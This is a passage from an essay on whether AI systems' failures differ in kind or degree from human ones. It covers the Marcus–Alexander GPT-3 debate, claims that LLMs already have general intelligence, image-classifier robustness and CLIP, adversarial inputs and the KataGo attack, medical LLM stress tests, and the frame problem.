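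Marcus had published his prompts, so Alexander could try them on a newer model, the version of GPT-3 available in June 2022. One prompt, from The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, described two trophies on a table and then added another. GPT-2 gave the total as five, and the 2022 version of GPT-3 gave it as three. GPT-2 had also failed the question about the clothes at the dry cleaner's. When Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis put it to the original GPT-3 in 2020, it answered, "I have a lot of clothes." The 2022 version correctly said where the clothes were. In a third prompt, someone with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. The original GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." The 2022 version had the person take a sip to see whether the grape juice had spoiled the taste.

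Alexander counted five to seven successes on nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and 4.5 out of 6 on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. The 2022 model still made some odd mistakes, such as answering that a third of a litre remained in a bottle after it broke and all the water came out.

These reruns probably exaggerate the improvement because of how the prompts were selected. Marcus and Davis, in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, published all 157 of their tests, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, and called these counts "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be difficult, tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped any that the game answered reasonably. Alexander then used prompts that an earlier model had failed. A new model that made just as many errors, but on different prompts, would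 still pass many of them.

The same record is a problem for Marcus too. In one prompt, a dining table is too wide for a doorway. With the setting that always selects the most probable continuation, GPT-3's solution was to saw the door in half and remove the top. With a setting that allows some randomness, its solution was to take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. The model had evidently learned that tables can be taken apart but used that fact unreliably, which looks more like a weak ability than a missing one.

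Some people suspected that OpenAI was correcting individual answers by hand. A blog post, *is open ai cooking the books on gpt 3* (2022), described a question about a meaningless correlation. GPT-3 had once answered it with different nonsense each time, but now gave the same sensible sentence every time. Alexander checked for hand correction by trying a similar prompt alongside each of Marcus's, and found no sign of special treatment. But OpenAI had also begun training its models on people's judgements of their answers, so we can't credit the newer GPT-3's whole improvement to size.

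A better test would use the same amount of effort to look for failures in each model, rather than the same prompts. Marcus came close to proposing one when he offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because he also expected them to succeed. Measuring how long the same testers need to find failures in each new model would have been more informative, since that time should keep growing if the difference is one of degree.

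### Whether a world model comes in degrees

Alexander replied to Marcus's deeper claim, about world models, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, also on Astral Codex Ten. He gave Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. A five-year-old has all the parts of a human brain but uses them less well than an adult, so Alexander asked whether she had a world model. He also cited interviews by the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria. In one, Luria told an Uzbek peasant that there are no camels in Germany and that a certain city is in Germany. The peasant replied that if it was a large city, there should be camels there. Alexander concluded that people gradually develop formal reasoning out of something like pattern-matching, if their age and culture allow it.

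One child is a small sample, and equal scores can have different causes. But the example does show that bad answers to such questions can't prove that a mechanism is missing, because a person who has the mechanism may give them too. Marcus replied that the comparison with Luria's subjects was irrelevant because nobody wants an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that copies human weaknesses.

Alexander also considered size. GPT-2 had about a billion adjustable numbers and GPT-3 about a hundred billion. He put the brain's equivalent at a hundred trillion, which he called an irresponsible estimate. On that estimate, a network 100,000 times smaller than the brain had reasoned a little, and one 1,000 times smaller had reasoned noticeably better. He could not see how anyone could conclude from this that a brain-sized network would fail.

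In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus objected that he had never claimed proof. Companies had spent enormous sums testing the idea that scale is enough, and he thought the remaining failures were evidence for trying something else. He also cited BIG-bench, a collection of tests whose 442 contributors found that many abilities improved with scale but that some would need new approaches.

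Marcus and Alexander disagreed less in their forecasts than their tone suggested. Marcus put the chance that AI needed a paradigm shift at 90%. Alexander gave a 40% chance that AGI would arrive without one, so he also thought a shift was more likely than not. They disagreed more about whether symbols would be part of the solution, which Marcus thought 80% likely and Alexander 34%. Marcus said he would count it as a paradigm shift if LLMs became one component of a larger system that could read and write symbolic statements in a memory. The notes Astra kept while playing ARC Prize's games come close to such a memory, although nobody had to write the games' rules into it.

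### The claim that machines already have general intelligence

Alexander argued that scaling might be enough. Chen, Belkin and colleagues went much further in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026), where they claimed that current LLMs already have general intelligence. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin is a machine learning theorist, and Leon Bergen is a linguist and computer scientist. They began with a common informal definition, under which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can.

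Chen and colleagues argue by inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence. We cannot look inside other people's heads, so we judge from what they say and do that they understand something. One good answer might be luck or memory, but good answers in mathematics, languages, science and practical matters are harder to explain without a general competence. Chen and colleagues think we should judge machines the same way, and that no single test is decisive.

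Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, according to Johnson, who described the article for the University of California. The first requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The third requires revolutionary discoveries, which hardly any human makes. They say that leading models have reached the first two, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much less evidence.

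The first tier is the weakest evidence. In a Turing test that another team at the same university ran in 2025, judges exchanged messages with a person and a program simultaneously, then said which was the person. They chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when the experimenters had instructed it to play a particular character, but only 36% of the time when they had not. They chose ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turns the user's remarks into questions, 23% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o. Since nobody thinks ELIZA is more intelligent than GPT-4o, the test must partly measure what judges expect a computer to sound like.

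Chen and colleagues then argue that general intelligence does not require perfection, since experts make mistakes in their own fields, or universality, since no person can do everything. They say it doesn't require a human way of thinking or superintelligence either. These exclusions are reasonable, and several popular objections to LLMs do rely on a higher standard for machines than for people.

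Their answers to the objections about missing capacities are less convincing. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reproduces several of these answers, along with criticism from philosophers. Chen and colleagues say a system has a world model if it can predict what would happen if circumstances were different. This is a much weaker requirement than the structured record of objects and relations that Marcus asks for, but it is at least testable, and models can fail it. By this standard, the two models whose recordings ARC Prize reviewed had poor world models of its new games.

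On agency, Chen and colleagues accept that LLMs do not form independent goals and usually act only when a user starts a task. They compare LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, which would count as intelligent if it answered every question correctly, even though it never spoke first. Will Conner, a commenter on the site, thought this comparison avoided the difficulty. He finds it plausible that general intelligence includes forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursuing them adaptively, which an oracle that only answers questions has never had to do.

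On embodiment, Chen and colleagues use the examples of an alien that communicates by radio and of Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Conner replied that Hawking had a body and acted on his own goals, and that people who think bodies matter are usually thinking of feedback from an environment. Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed that Chen and colleagues had changed their definition. They began with almost all the cognitive tasks that humans can do, but when some of those tasks turned out to involve movement, they called requiring them an anthropocentric bias.

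So the argument does lower the standard in places. It also relies on a different example to excuse each gap, and no single example has all the gaps at once. Hawking could hardly move, the oracle has no goals of its own, and a chess master who needed ten years to learn plays as well as one who learned in a year. The chess comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the two masters are equal only at chess. The faster learner would have an advantage at an unfamiliar game, and handling the unfamiliar is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence.

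A critic on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) complained that the bar was low for another reason, since a person with an LLM's memory and access to data ought to do far better than an ordinary person. The same discussion contains a good point in favour of Chen and colleagues, against the claim by Marcus and others that networks only interpolate between their training examples. It is easy to see whether a new case falls between old ones when each example has one measurement, but when each has thousands, a new case almost always lies outside the range of the old ones in some direction. Almost everything a network does with new inputs then counts as extrapolation, so the claim that LLMs cannot extrapolate needs a more exact meaning before it can mark a difference in kind.

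### The reply, and what would count against it

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* is the long version of a short response that Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published in *Nature*. They say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that Chen and colleagues replaced this with success on tests. Benchmarks isolate narrow skills, and developers now often train on the benchmarks themselves or on data made to resemble them. A high score may therefore be weak evidence of how a system copes with novelty or changing objectives. They add that similar outputs can come from quite different processes.

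The point about benchmarks is sound, and François Chollet, the creator of the ARC puzzles, had made it earlier. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes his view that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can produce with enough training data. This criticism applies fairly strongly to the olympiad medals in the second tier, since past olympiad problems make excellent training material.

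The appeal to the original definition is weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter, whose scale has no threshold for general intelligence. It can show that current systems could score higher, but not that they fall short of general intelligence. Later in the article, Quattrociocchi and colleagues criticize definitions based on behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with citing a measure that counts only behaviour. Their use of economic evidence is similarly inconsistent. They object to defining AGI by the work it can do, but then argue against its arrival by citing an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years.

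*Nature* also published *AI and the human mind*, a letter in which Vannacci (2026) used the inference to the best explanation against machine intelligence. Vannacci argued that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of what they do, whereas we can explain what LLMs do by the fact that engineers built them to predict tokens. Vannacci would accept that a system was AGI only if its known mechanism could not fully explain its behaviour. No computer could pass this test, since its program and data always account for what it does. People would also fail it if neuroscientists one day explained every human action by the firing of neurons.

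*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) rejects the benchmark evidence on even more general grounds. It argues that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems that a builder would have to model. Only an agreed case of AGI would directly refute this, and people disagree about what would count as one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) examines the claim that AI has arrived because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many individual tasks, and finds that whether the claim is true depends heavily on which family of definitions it uses.

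Quattrociocchi and colleagues list shortcomings that later systems could overcome, such as a lack of persistent goals, trouble with long tasks and dependence on people to set up and correct the work. They do not say how much improvement would be enough. Marcus was more definite in 2022, when he promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a future GPT-10, just like GPT-3 except for its size, could read whole novels, watch whole films, answer subtle questions about the characters and tell people when to laugh. Developers have since changed how they train models as well as how large they make them, so a success today would not meet his terms. It would show that machines can follow a story, but the two sides could still argue about whether scale or the new training methods was responsible.

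## Robustness when the data change

Researchers have been measuring robustness for longer than the other three markers, mostly in image classification. An image classifier names what is in a picture, and researchers can easily collect new pictures or alter old ones to test it. A distribution shift is a change between the data a system was trained on and the data it is used on.

A natural shift involves unaltered images from a different source, such as sketches, or photographs of objects at odd angles. Researchers compare a system's accuracy on these images with its accuracy on ordinary test images. To test synthetic corruption, they use a program that adds effects such as noise, blur or artificial snow to the ordinary images. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered to make a particular system fail, usually by searching for a change too small for people to notice. Success at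 one of these tests does not guarantee success at another. For example, *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that networks can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

### A second ImageNet test

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, from breeds of dog to payphones. Progress on it in the 2010s did much to revive interest in neural networks, and by the end of the decade the best models outperformed people by some measures. The human error rate usually cited is 5.1%, from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). That was the result of one expert who had learned the categories and could name up to five per image. A second expert had an error rate of 12.0%.

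Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked whether the models' scores would hold up on a new test built the same way as the old one. They collected photographs from Flickr, the source of the original images, that had been uploaded at around the same time. They showed online workers grids of 48 candidate images and asked them to select those in a given category. The share of workers who select an image is its selection frequency. For the main version of the new test, Recht and colleagues chose ten images per category with about the same selection frequencies as the old images, and removed any with wrong labels.

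Every model did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the network that had started the boom in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. One possible explanation was that researchers had spent years adjusting their models to the old test. In that case, the newest models should have lost the most, since their designers had had the most opportunity to adjust them. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and a straight line described the results well:

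new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A model that scored 10 points higher than another on the old test therefore scored about 11 points higher on the new one, so the progress was real even though the scores themselves did not hold up.

Recht and colleagues showed how such a line could arise. Suppose each image has a difficulty, τ, and each model has a skill, s, and the model classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). Φ comes from the bell curve and turns any number into a probability, so 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 84%. If the new images are harder by a fixed amount, the number fed into Φ falls by the same amount for every model. The actual results come close to this, since the drop was about a third of a unit for both AlexNet and the best model. They offered this only as an illustration, but it fits the idea that these models have different amounts of one ability.

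People's scores do not seem to fall on the same line as the models'. The team also rebuilt CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, and gave people the images that the models most often got wrong. Average human accuracy was about the same on the new images as on the old ones. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people also did about equally well on the old and new ImageNet tests.

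The new images were evidently harder for machines, probably because of how people chose them. Recht and colleagues made two other versions of the test from the same Flickr photographs. Accuracy fell by only 3.2 points on average when they required a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and it rose by 2.1 points when they took the ten most frequently selected images in each category.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the main version was also harder than its makers had intended. With about ten workers per image, selection frequency is partly luck. An image selected by seven workers out of ten might be selected by only 60% of all workers. Choosing images by their measured frequency therefore lets in some that are less clear than that frequency suggests. Correcting for this accounted for all but about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point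 drop in accuracy, but it doesn't explain why the harder images reduced machines' accuracy more than people's.

Wrong labels also distort measures of robustness. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected better labels for the original test and found that recent models had improved substantially less than the old labels suggested. Mislabelled images are especially common among those that models get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined images from the rebuilt test that were selected by a screen for model failures. On these images, 36 other models averaged 23%, but they averaged 45% on the subset of these images whose labels people had verified. Bad labels explained much of the apparent failure, though 45% is still well below the models' 72% on the whole test.

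### Corrupted images and effective robustness

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, altered ImageNet test images in 15 ways, including motion blur, fog, frost and compression, each at five levels of severity. Because some corruptions are harder than others, they added up a model's error rates over the five levels of each corruption and divided by AlexNet's total. AlexNet therefore scores 100%, and lower scores are better.

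ResNet-50, a much better network from 2015, made 77% as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images, on average, compared with 55% as many on clean images, so corruption removed some of its advantage. Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how much corruption raised each network's error above its clean-image level, and found almost no improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50. A second benchmark used short sequences in which, for example, a picture slides sideways one pixel at a time. The networks changed their answers surprisingly often.

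Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged researchers from training on these corruptions. Earlier studies had found that a network trained on one type of blur did not necessarily cope with other types, so training on 15 corruptions may not help a network with a sixteenth. People, by contrast, have no trouble with an Instagram filter they have never seen before.

It was also unclear whether progress on artificial fog would help with real changes. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to find out. They first had to separate robustness from accuracy, because a model that does better on ordinary images usually does better on shifted ones as well. They plotted the two accuracies for 78 standard models and fitted a curve, β, which predicts accuracy on the shifted images from accuracy on the ordinary ones. The effective robustness of a model f is how far it beats the prediction:

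ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on ordinary images and acc₂ is accuracy on shifted ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's ordinary accuracy predicts it will classify 63% of a set of sketches correctly, but it gets 70% right. Its effective robustness is 7 percentage points. If it had scored 63%, its effective robustness would be zero, even if older models scored lower.

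The collection included 86 models whose designers had tried to make them robust, for instance by training them on distorted or adversarial images. Most had little or no effective robustness to natural shifts. Robustness to corruptions was only weakly correlated with robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test (r = 0.24), and robustness to adversarial attacks was not correlated with it (r = −0.05). Some adversarially trained models did better than predicted on a test of neighbouring video frames, but they were so much less accurate overall than ordinary models that they still classified fewer of the frames correctly.

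Training on larger and more varied collections of images was the only method that helped with several natural shifts, and it didn't help much. In the best case, it reduced the drop on the rebuilt test from 8.6 points to 7.5. One network that was trained on 300 times as many images as usual had no effective robustness. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on random fractions of ImageNet, as small as one thirty-second. Larger fractions gave higher accuracy but the same effective robustness. In 2020, more data of the same kind did not seem to close the gap, and Taori and colleagues thought new algorithmic ideas would probably be necessary.

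### How a shortcut passes the usual test

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many of these failures occur because networks often learn shortcuts that stop working when the data change. Mitchell suspected that similar shortcuts were behind high reading scores.

Researchers trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers put the shapes in other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to tell stars from moons by their position rather than their shape.

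A network could fit the training pictures by at least three rules: shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. An ordinary test cannot distinguish these rules because its pictures come from the same distribution as the training data. Moving the shapes tests whether the network relies on position, and changing their sizes tests whether it counts white pixels. Marcus's copying example presents the same difficulty, since its training pairs also fitted several rules, and the remedy is similar. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have relied on position because of how it is built.

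Animals and people take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. Students can likewise get good marks in a multiple-choice exam by memorizing a chapter they don't understand. So taking shortcuts can't show that a system differs in kind from living things. Evidence of such a difference would have to be that the system keeps taking shortcuts when its training data rule them out, or that it needs far more data than an animal to stop.

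### Why CLIP did better

The prospects for robustness to natural shifts changed in 2021, when OpenAI released CLIP, a system trained on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a piece of text. Training makes each image's list similar to its own caption's list and different from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a phrase for each category, such as "a photo of a banana", and picks the closest. It can therefore classify ImageNet's test images without training on ImageNet's labelled examples.

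*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the OpenAI paper that introduced CLIP, reports that the model closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on naturally shifted images. When the researchers adapted CLIP to ImageNet using the ImageNet training images, its accuracy on that test rose by 9.2 points, about as much as the field had gained in three years, but its average accuracy on the shifted images fell slightly.

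CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, any of which might have made it robust. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested them one at a time. To test the effect of language, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the photographs with this text, as CLIP was trained, and another on the same photographs with ordinary category labels. The model that learned from text was no more robust. They also replaced the captions in a large set of images with category labels, and found that an ordinary classifier trained on the result could match CLIP's method. Earlier work had shown that random fractions of a dataset give the same effective robustness, so the size of the training set did not explain the difference either. Fang, Ilharco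 and colleagues concluded that almost all of CLIP's robustness came from which images it had trained on.

*Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) questions whether captions contribute so little, but there is little doubt that the images matter. The prediction that robustness would require new algorithms therefore looks partly wrong. CLIP's method mattered mainly because it could use captioned web images, which nobody had to label by hand.

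This leaves open whether CLIP was better at handling unfamiliar images or had been trained on more images like those in the tests. ImageNet consists almost entirely of photographs, but CLIP's training images came from the web, which has many sketches. Two studies, led by the same researcher a year apart, tested this by removing images from CLIP's training data.

The first was by Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*. They started with about 200 million web images plus ImageNet's training set. For each sketch in a standard test, they found the most similar image in ImageNet, then deleted every web image that resembled the sketch more closely than that. This removed 8.3 million images, including near copies of some of the test sketches. When they retrained CLIP from scratch, its accuracy on the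 sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet model with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would have scored about 14%, so CLIP still had an effective robustness of roughly 30 points without having seen near copies of the test sketches.

But deleting the closest matches to a sketch of a dog leaves plenty of other sketches in the training data. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues set out to remove the whole style. They sorted thousands of web images by hand into photographs, renditions (sketches, paintings and other art) and ambiguous cases, then used these to train a classifier to sort the rest. With it, they found that the data from the 2023 study still contained at least 11 million renditions. They then trained CLIP on different sets of 57 million images and tested it on photographs and renditions.

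| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none. More photographs did not make up for the missing renditions. At every training-set size from 4 million to 57 million images, a model trained only on photographs was about 40% as accurate on renditions as a model trained on a random sample of the same size.

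The two results are compatible because CLIP needs to have seen sketches, but not a sketch of a dog like the one in the test. It can probably combine what it learned about dogs from photographs with what it learned about sketching from drawings of other things, although the 2023 paper left this open. Such recombination is more than memory and resembles the compositionality that Lake and colleagues considered essential to human learning, but it falls far short of recognizing a dog in the first drawing one ever sees.

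Most of CLIP's success with renditions is therefore better described as the result of a wider training distribution than as robustness. OpenAI's researchers had suspected something similar. CLIP correctly read only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a classic dataset, while a very simple statistical method did better. Almost nothing in CLIP's training data looked like those digits. The researchers wrote that CLIP did little to address the underlying brittleness of deep learning and relied on the "naive assumption" that a varied enough dataset would make everything familiar.

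Adding drawings to the training data removes the weakness with drawings, so that weakness is not a difference in kind. Critics can reply that the underlying weakness is the need for examples of each new style, which adding drawings doesn't remove. Some evidence suggests that even this need is a matter of degree. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2024 that a model trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions in its training data to reach the same accuracy on renditions.

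### People and machines on the same images

Nearly everyone grows up with picture books, so it is hard to tell whether people can recognize drawings without having trained on any. The closest thing to a fair test is an experiment that the psychologists Julian Hochberg and Virginia Brooks published in 1962. They brought up a child with almost no exposure to pictures until he was 19 months old, then showed him line drawings and photographs of familiar objects. He named most of them. One child is not much evidence, but his result suggests that people need few or no examples of drawings to make sense of them.

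The CLIP paper also compared people with CLIP. Five people looked at each of 3,669 photographs of cats and dogs and tried to name the breed from a list of 37. Without examples, they got 54% right, against 93.5% for CLIP, which had presumably been trained on many captions that named breeds. After seeing one photograph of each breed, they got 76% right, and almost all of the improvement was on images they had been unsure about. CLIP used examples much less effectively. On ImageNet, a classifier built on CLIP's features needed 16 labelled images per category to match CLIP's performance with none. CLIP had also been trained on 12.8 billion images, counting repeats, which would take 405 years to view at one per second.

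CLIP identified pets more accurately than these people did, but the people learned faster. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, a 2021 paper that tested people and networks on the same distorted images, has a title that fairly summarizes the wider evidence. By then, the best networks got more of the images right than people who saw each one only briefly. But the networks and the people still tended to be wrong about different images, which suggests that they used different cues.

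Even a large difference between people and machines can come from how experimenters choose the images. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) re-examines an experiment by Ullman and colleagues, who cropped or blurred photographs step by step until most people could no longer name the object. At the last step, human accuracy dropped by 71 percentage points, while that of computer vision algorithms dropped by 14. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the algorithms lack.

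However, they had picked the last step by finding where people failed, which almost guaranteed a sharp drop for people. When other researchers cropped images to the point where a network failed, the network had the larger drop. Tests built from machines' mistakes have the reverse problem. Taori and colleagues examined one set of images that ResNet-50 had got wrong. Networks better than ResNet-50 quickly caught up, gaining at least 8 points on this set for every point they gained on ImageNet.

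### Adversarial inputs and the Go programs

Natural shifts and corruptions test how a system does on average, while adversarial inputs test the worst case. Hendrycks and Dietterich write adversarial robustness as

min P(f(x + δ) = y), over all δ smaller than b

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, f is the classifier and δ is a change to the image no larger than a small limit b. An attacker who has a copy of the network can calculate how each pixel affects the network's error, adjust every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeat. In one type of attack tested by Taori and colleagues, no pixel could change by more than 2/255 of its range. Changes this small are practically invisible to people, but they can make a network confidently misidentify the picture.

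The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack a network while training it and teach it the right answers. Many other defences seemed to work until somebody designed a new attack. Adversarial training had made limited progress by 2024, when Bartoldson and colleagues reported 74% accuracy under a standard set of attacks on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The best networks get nearly every unaltered CIFAR-10 image right. They predicted that larger networks and more data would slowly raise accuracy under attack to about 90%. They estimated that people would also reach about 90% on the attacked images, because some attacks changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. On this narrow test, the difference between people and machines looks like one of degree, though closing it by scale alone would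 be impractically expensive.

Board games offer a clearer case, because wrong labels can't explain the failures. KataGo, an open-source Go program in the tradition of AlphaGo, plays far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, published by Wang, Gleave and colleagues in 2023, describes a second program trained purely to beat it. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although amateurs could easily beat the second program. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounded the ring while KataGo failed to detect the danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the strategy and used it to beat KataGo himself.

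The team then tried three defences: training KataGo on such positions, repeatedly training it against new attackers, and replacing its convolutional network with a different design. Some of these stopped the original attack, but none withstood newly trained attackers, and most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring. KataGo had played millions of games without learning a general rule about rings, which a person can grasp after seeing one captured. This is among the best evidence that a highly skilled system can have a weakness that more of the same training doesn't fix.

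The attacking program found KataGo's weakness by playing an enormous number of games against a fixed version of it. Nobody has searched a human champion for weaknesses so thoroughly, and a champion would adapt during the search. People may well have this sort of blind spot too. But a champion who lost to such a trick would probably not fall for it again the next day, whereas KataGo remained vulnerable even after retraining.

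### Medical tests of today's larger models

Today's LLMs are harder to test under a natural shift because, as with CLIP, their training data already cover so much of the world. Researchers often change the question instead and check whether the answer changes when it shouldn't, as they have done by rewording mathematics problems. Medicine is well suited to this kind of test because mistakes there matter and models do well on its exams.

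Neural networks have also relied on shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe one that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and to guess based on how common pneumonia was there.

*The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), by a team at Microsoft Research, tested six leading models for similar problems, using six medical benchmarks that combine text and images. The models often chose the right answer even after the researchers removed the image the question was about. The models also changed their answers after trivial edits to the prompt, and gave convincing but flawed explanations. Newer models with higher scores were sometimes as brittle as older ones, or more so.

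A model that answers correctly without the image is not always using a shortcut, because the question may mention the patient's age, symptoms and history, and a good doctor could sometimes guess the diagnosis from these too. But a question that can be answered without the image is a poor test of whether a model can read a scan. The changed answers are stronger evidence against the models, because a doctor who understood the case would not change a diagnosis over a trivial difference in wording.

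Other models held up better on some tasks than on others. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max on medical cases with added distracting, contradictory or emotional material. All four remained good at judging which problem was most urgent, and reversed only about 5% of these judgements. But emotional language reduced GPT-5's score on the study's main index by 39%, the largest drop among the four. In 5 of 40 cases with contradictory information, GPT-5 abandoned a correct judgement that the other three models kept.

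A single missing mechanism does not easily explain that pattern, since models of broadly similar design failed in different places and some of their judgements were stable. The pattern fits better with abilities that are present but unreliable, like GPT-3's knowledge that a table can be taken apart. Developers have since released stronger models, but higher scores on the original medical questions would not show whether these models are also steadier. Researchers would have to test them on altered versions of the questions, preferably with new alterations that the developers have not seen.

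## Common sense and how it is tested

A doctor who gives the same diagnosis no matter how someone words the case knows which details matter. In everyday life, people call this common sense, and AI researchers have wanted machines to have it since the 1950s. They first tried to write it down as rules, and more recently they have tested whether machines learn it from text and video.

### McCarthy's airport and the frame problem

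In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), John McCarthy described a program called the advice taker, which would store facts as sentences of formal logic and deduce what to do from them. In his example, a person sitting at a desk at home wants to get to the airport. The program is given the facts that the desk and the car are at home, that the home and the airport are in the same county, that people can walk around at home and that they can drive anywhere in the county. It deduces that the person should walk to the car and then drive to the airport. McCarthy held that a program has common sense if it deduces for itself a wide enough range of immediate consequences from what it already knows and what it is told.

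Describing actions in logic turned out to be harder than this example suggests, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains. Suppose a program has two rules: painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving an object puts it in the new place. Someone paints a red object in the house blue, then moves it to the garden. A person would conclude that the object is now blue and in the garden, but the program can deduce only that it is in the garden, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

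The programmer can add a rule that moving an object doesn't change its colour and another that painting it doesn't change its position. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a program with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N of these rules. With 100 actions and 500 properties, that is nearly 50,000 rules.

A better solution is to assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express this default, because adding a fact never cancels an earlier conclusion. If someone moves the object into a pot of paint, for example, we have to withdraw the conclusion that its colour stayed the same. Logicians therefore developed systems in which new information can cancel old conclusions, and these have more or less solved the technical problem.

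Philosophers saw a larger problem behind the technical one. A robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard has to update its beliefs. The room temperature and the teapot's position stay the same, but any spoon in the cup has moved too. The robot cannot check every belief after every movement, so it should check only the relevant ones, but which ones are relevant depends on the task. If the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, and if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf is now clear. Hubert Dreyfus saw an endless regress here, because recognizing the context also requires picking out relevant features, which requires a wider context.

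This argument was aimed at machines that store their beliefs as a list of sentences. LLMs have no such list to search, so the regress does not apply to them in the same way. But they still have to use the right piece of knowledge at the right time, and many of their remaining failures are failures to do this.

### Writing common sense down

In 1984, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, which *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) describes as the first large-scale database of commonsense knowledge. Lenat's team wrote down rules that people rarely state. PlanetKR's obituary, *Douglas B. Lenat*, mentions the rules that you can't be in two places at once and that you hold a coffee cup with its open end up.

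Stating such rules precisely is difficult. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, compare "Every Swede has a king" with "Every Swede has a mother". The sentences have the same form, but all Swedes share one king and do not all share one mother. A logic rich enough to express everything people can say in English makes deduction much too slow, so most symbolic systems use a simpler one. Cyc kept the rich logic and used more than a thousand specialized reasoning modules to speed it up. Most everyday rules also have exceptions. Lenat and Marcus point out that even the rule that everyone has a mother who is a different, older person must have exceptions, or there would already have been infinitely many people.

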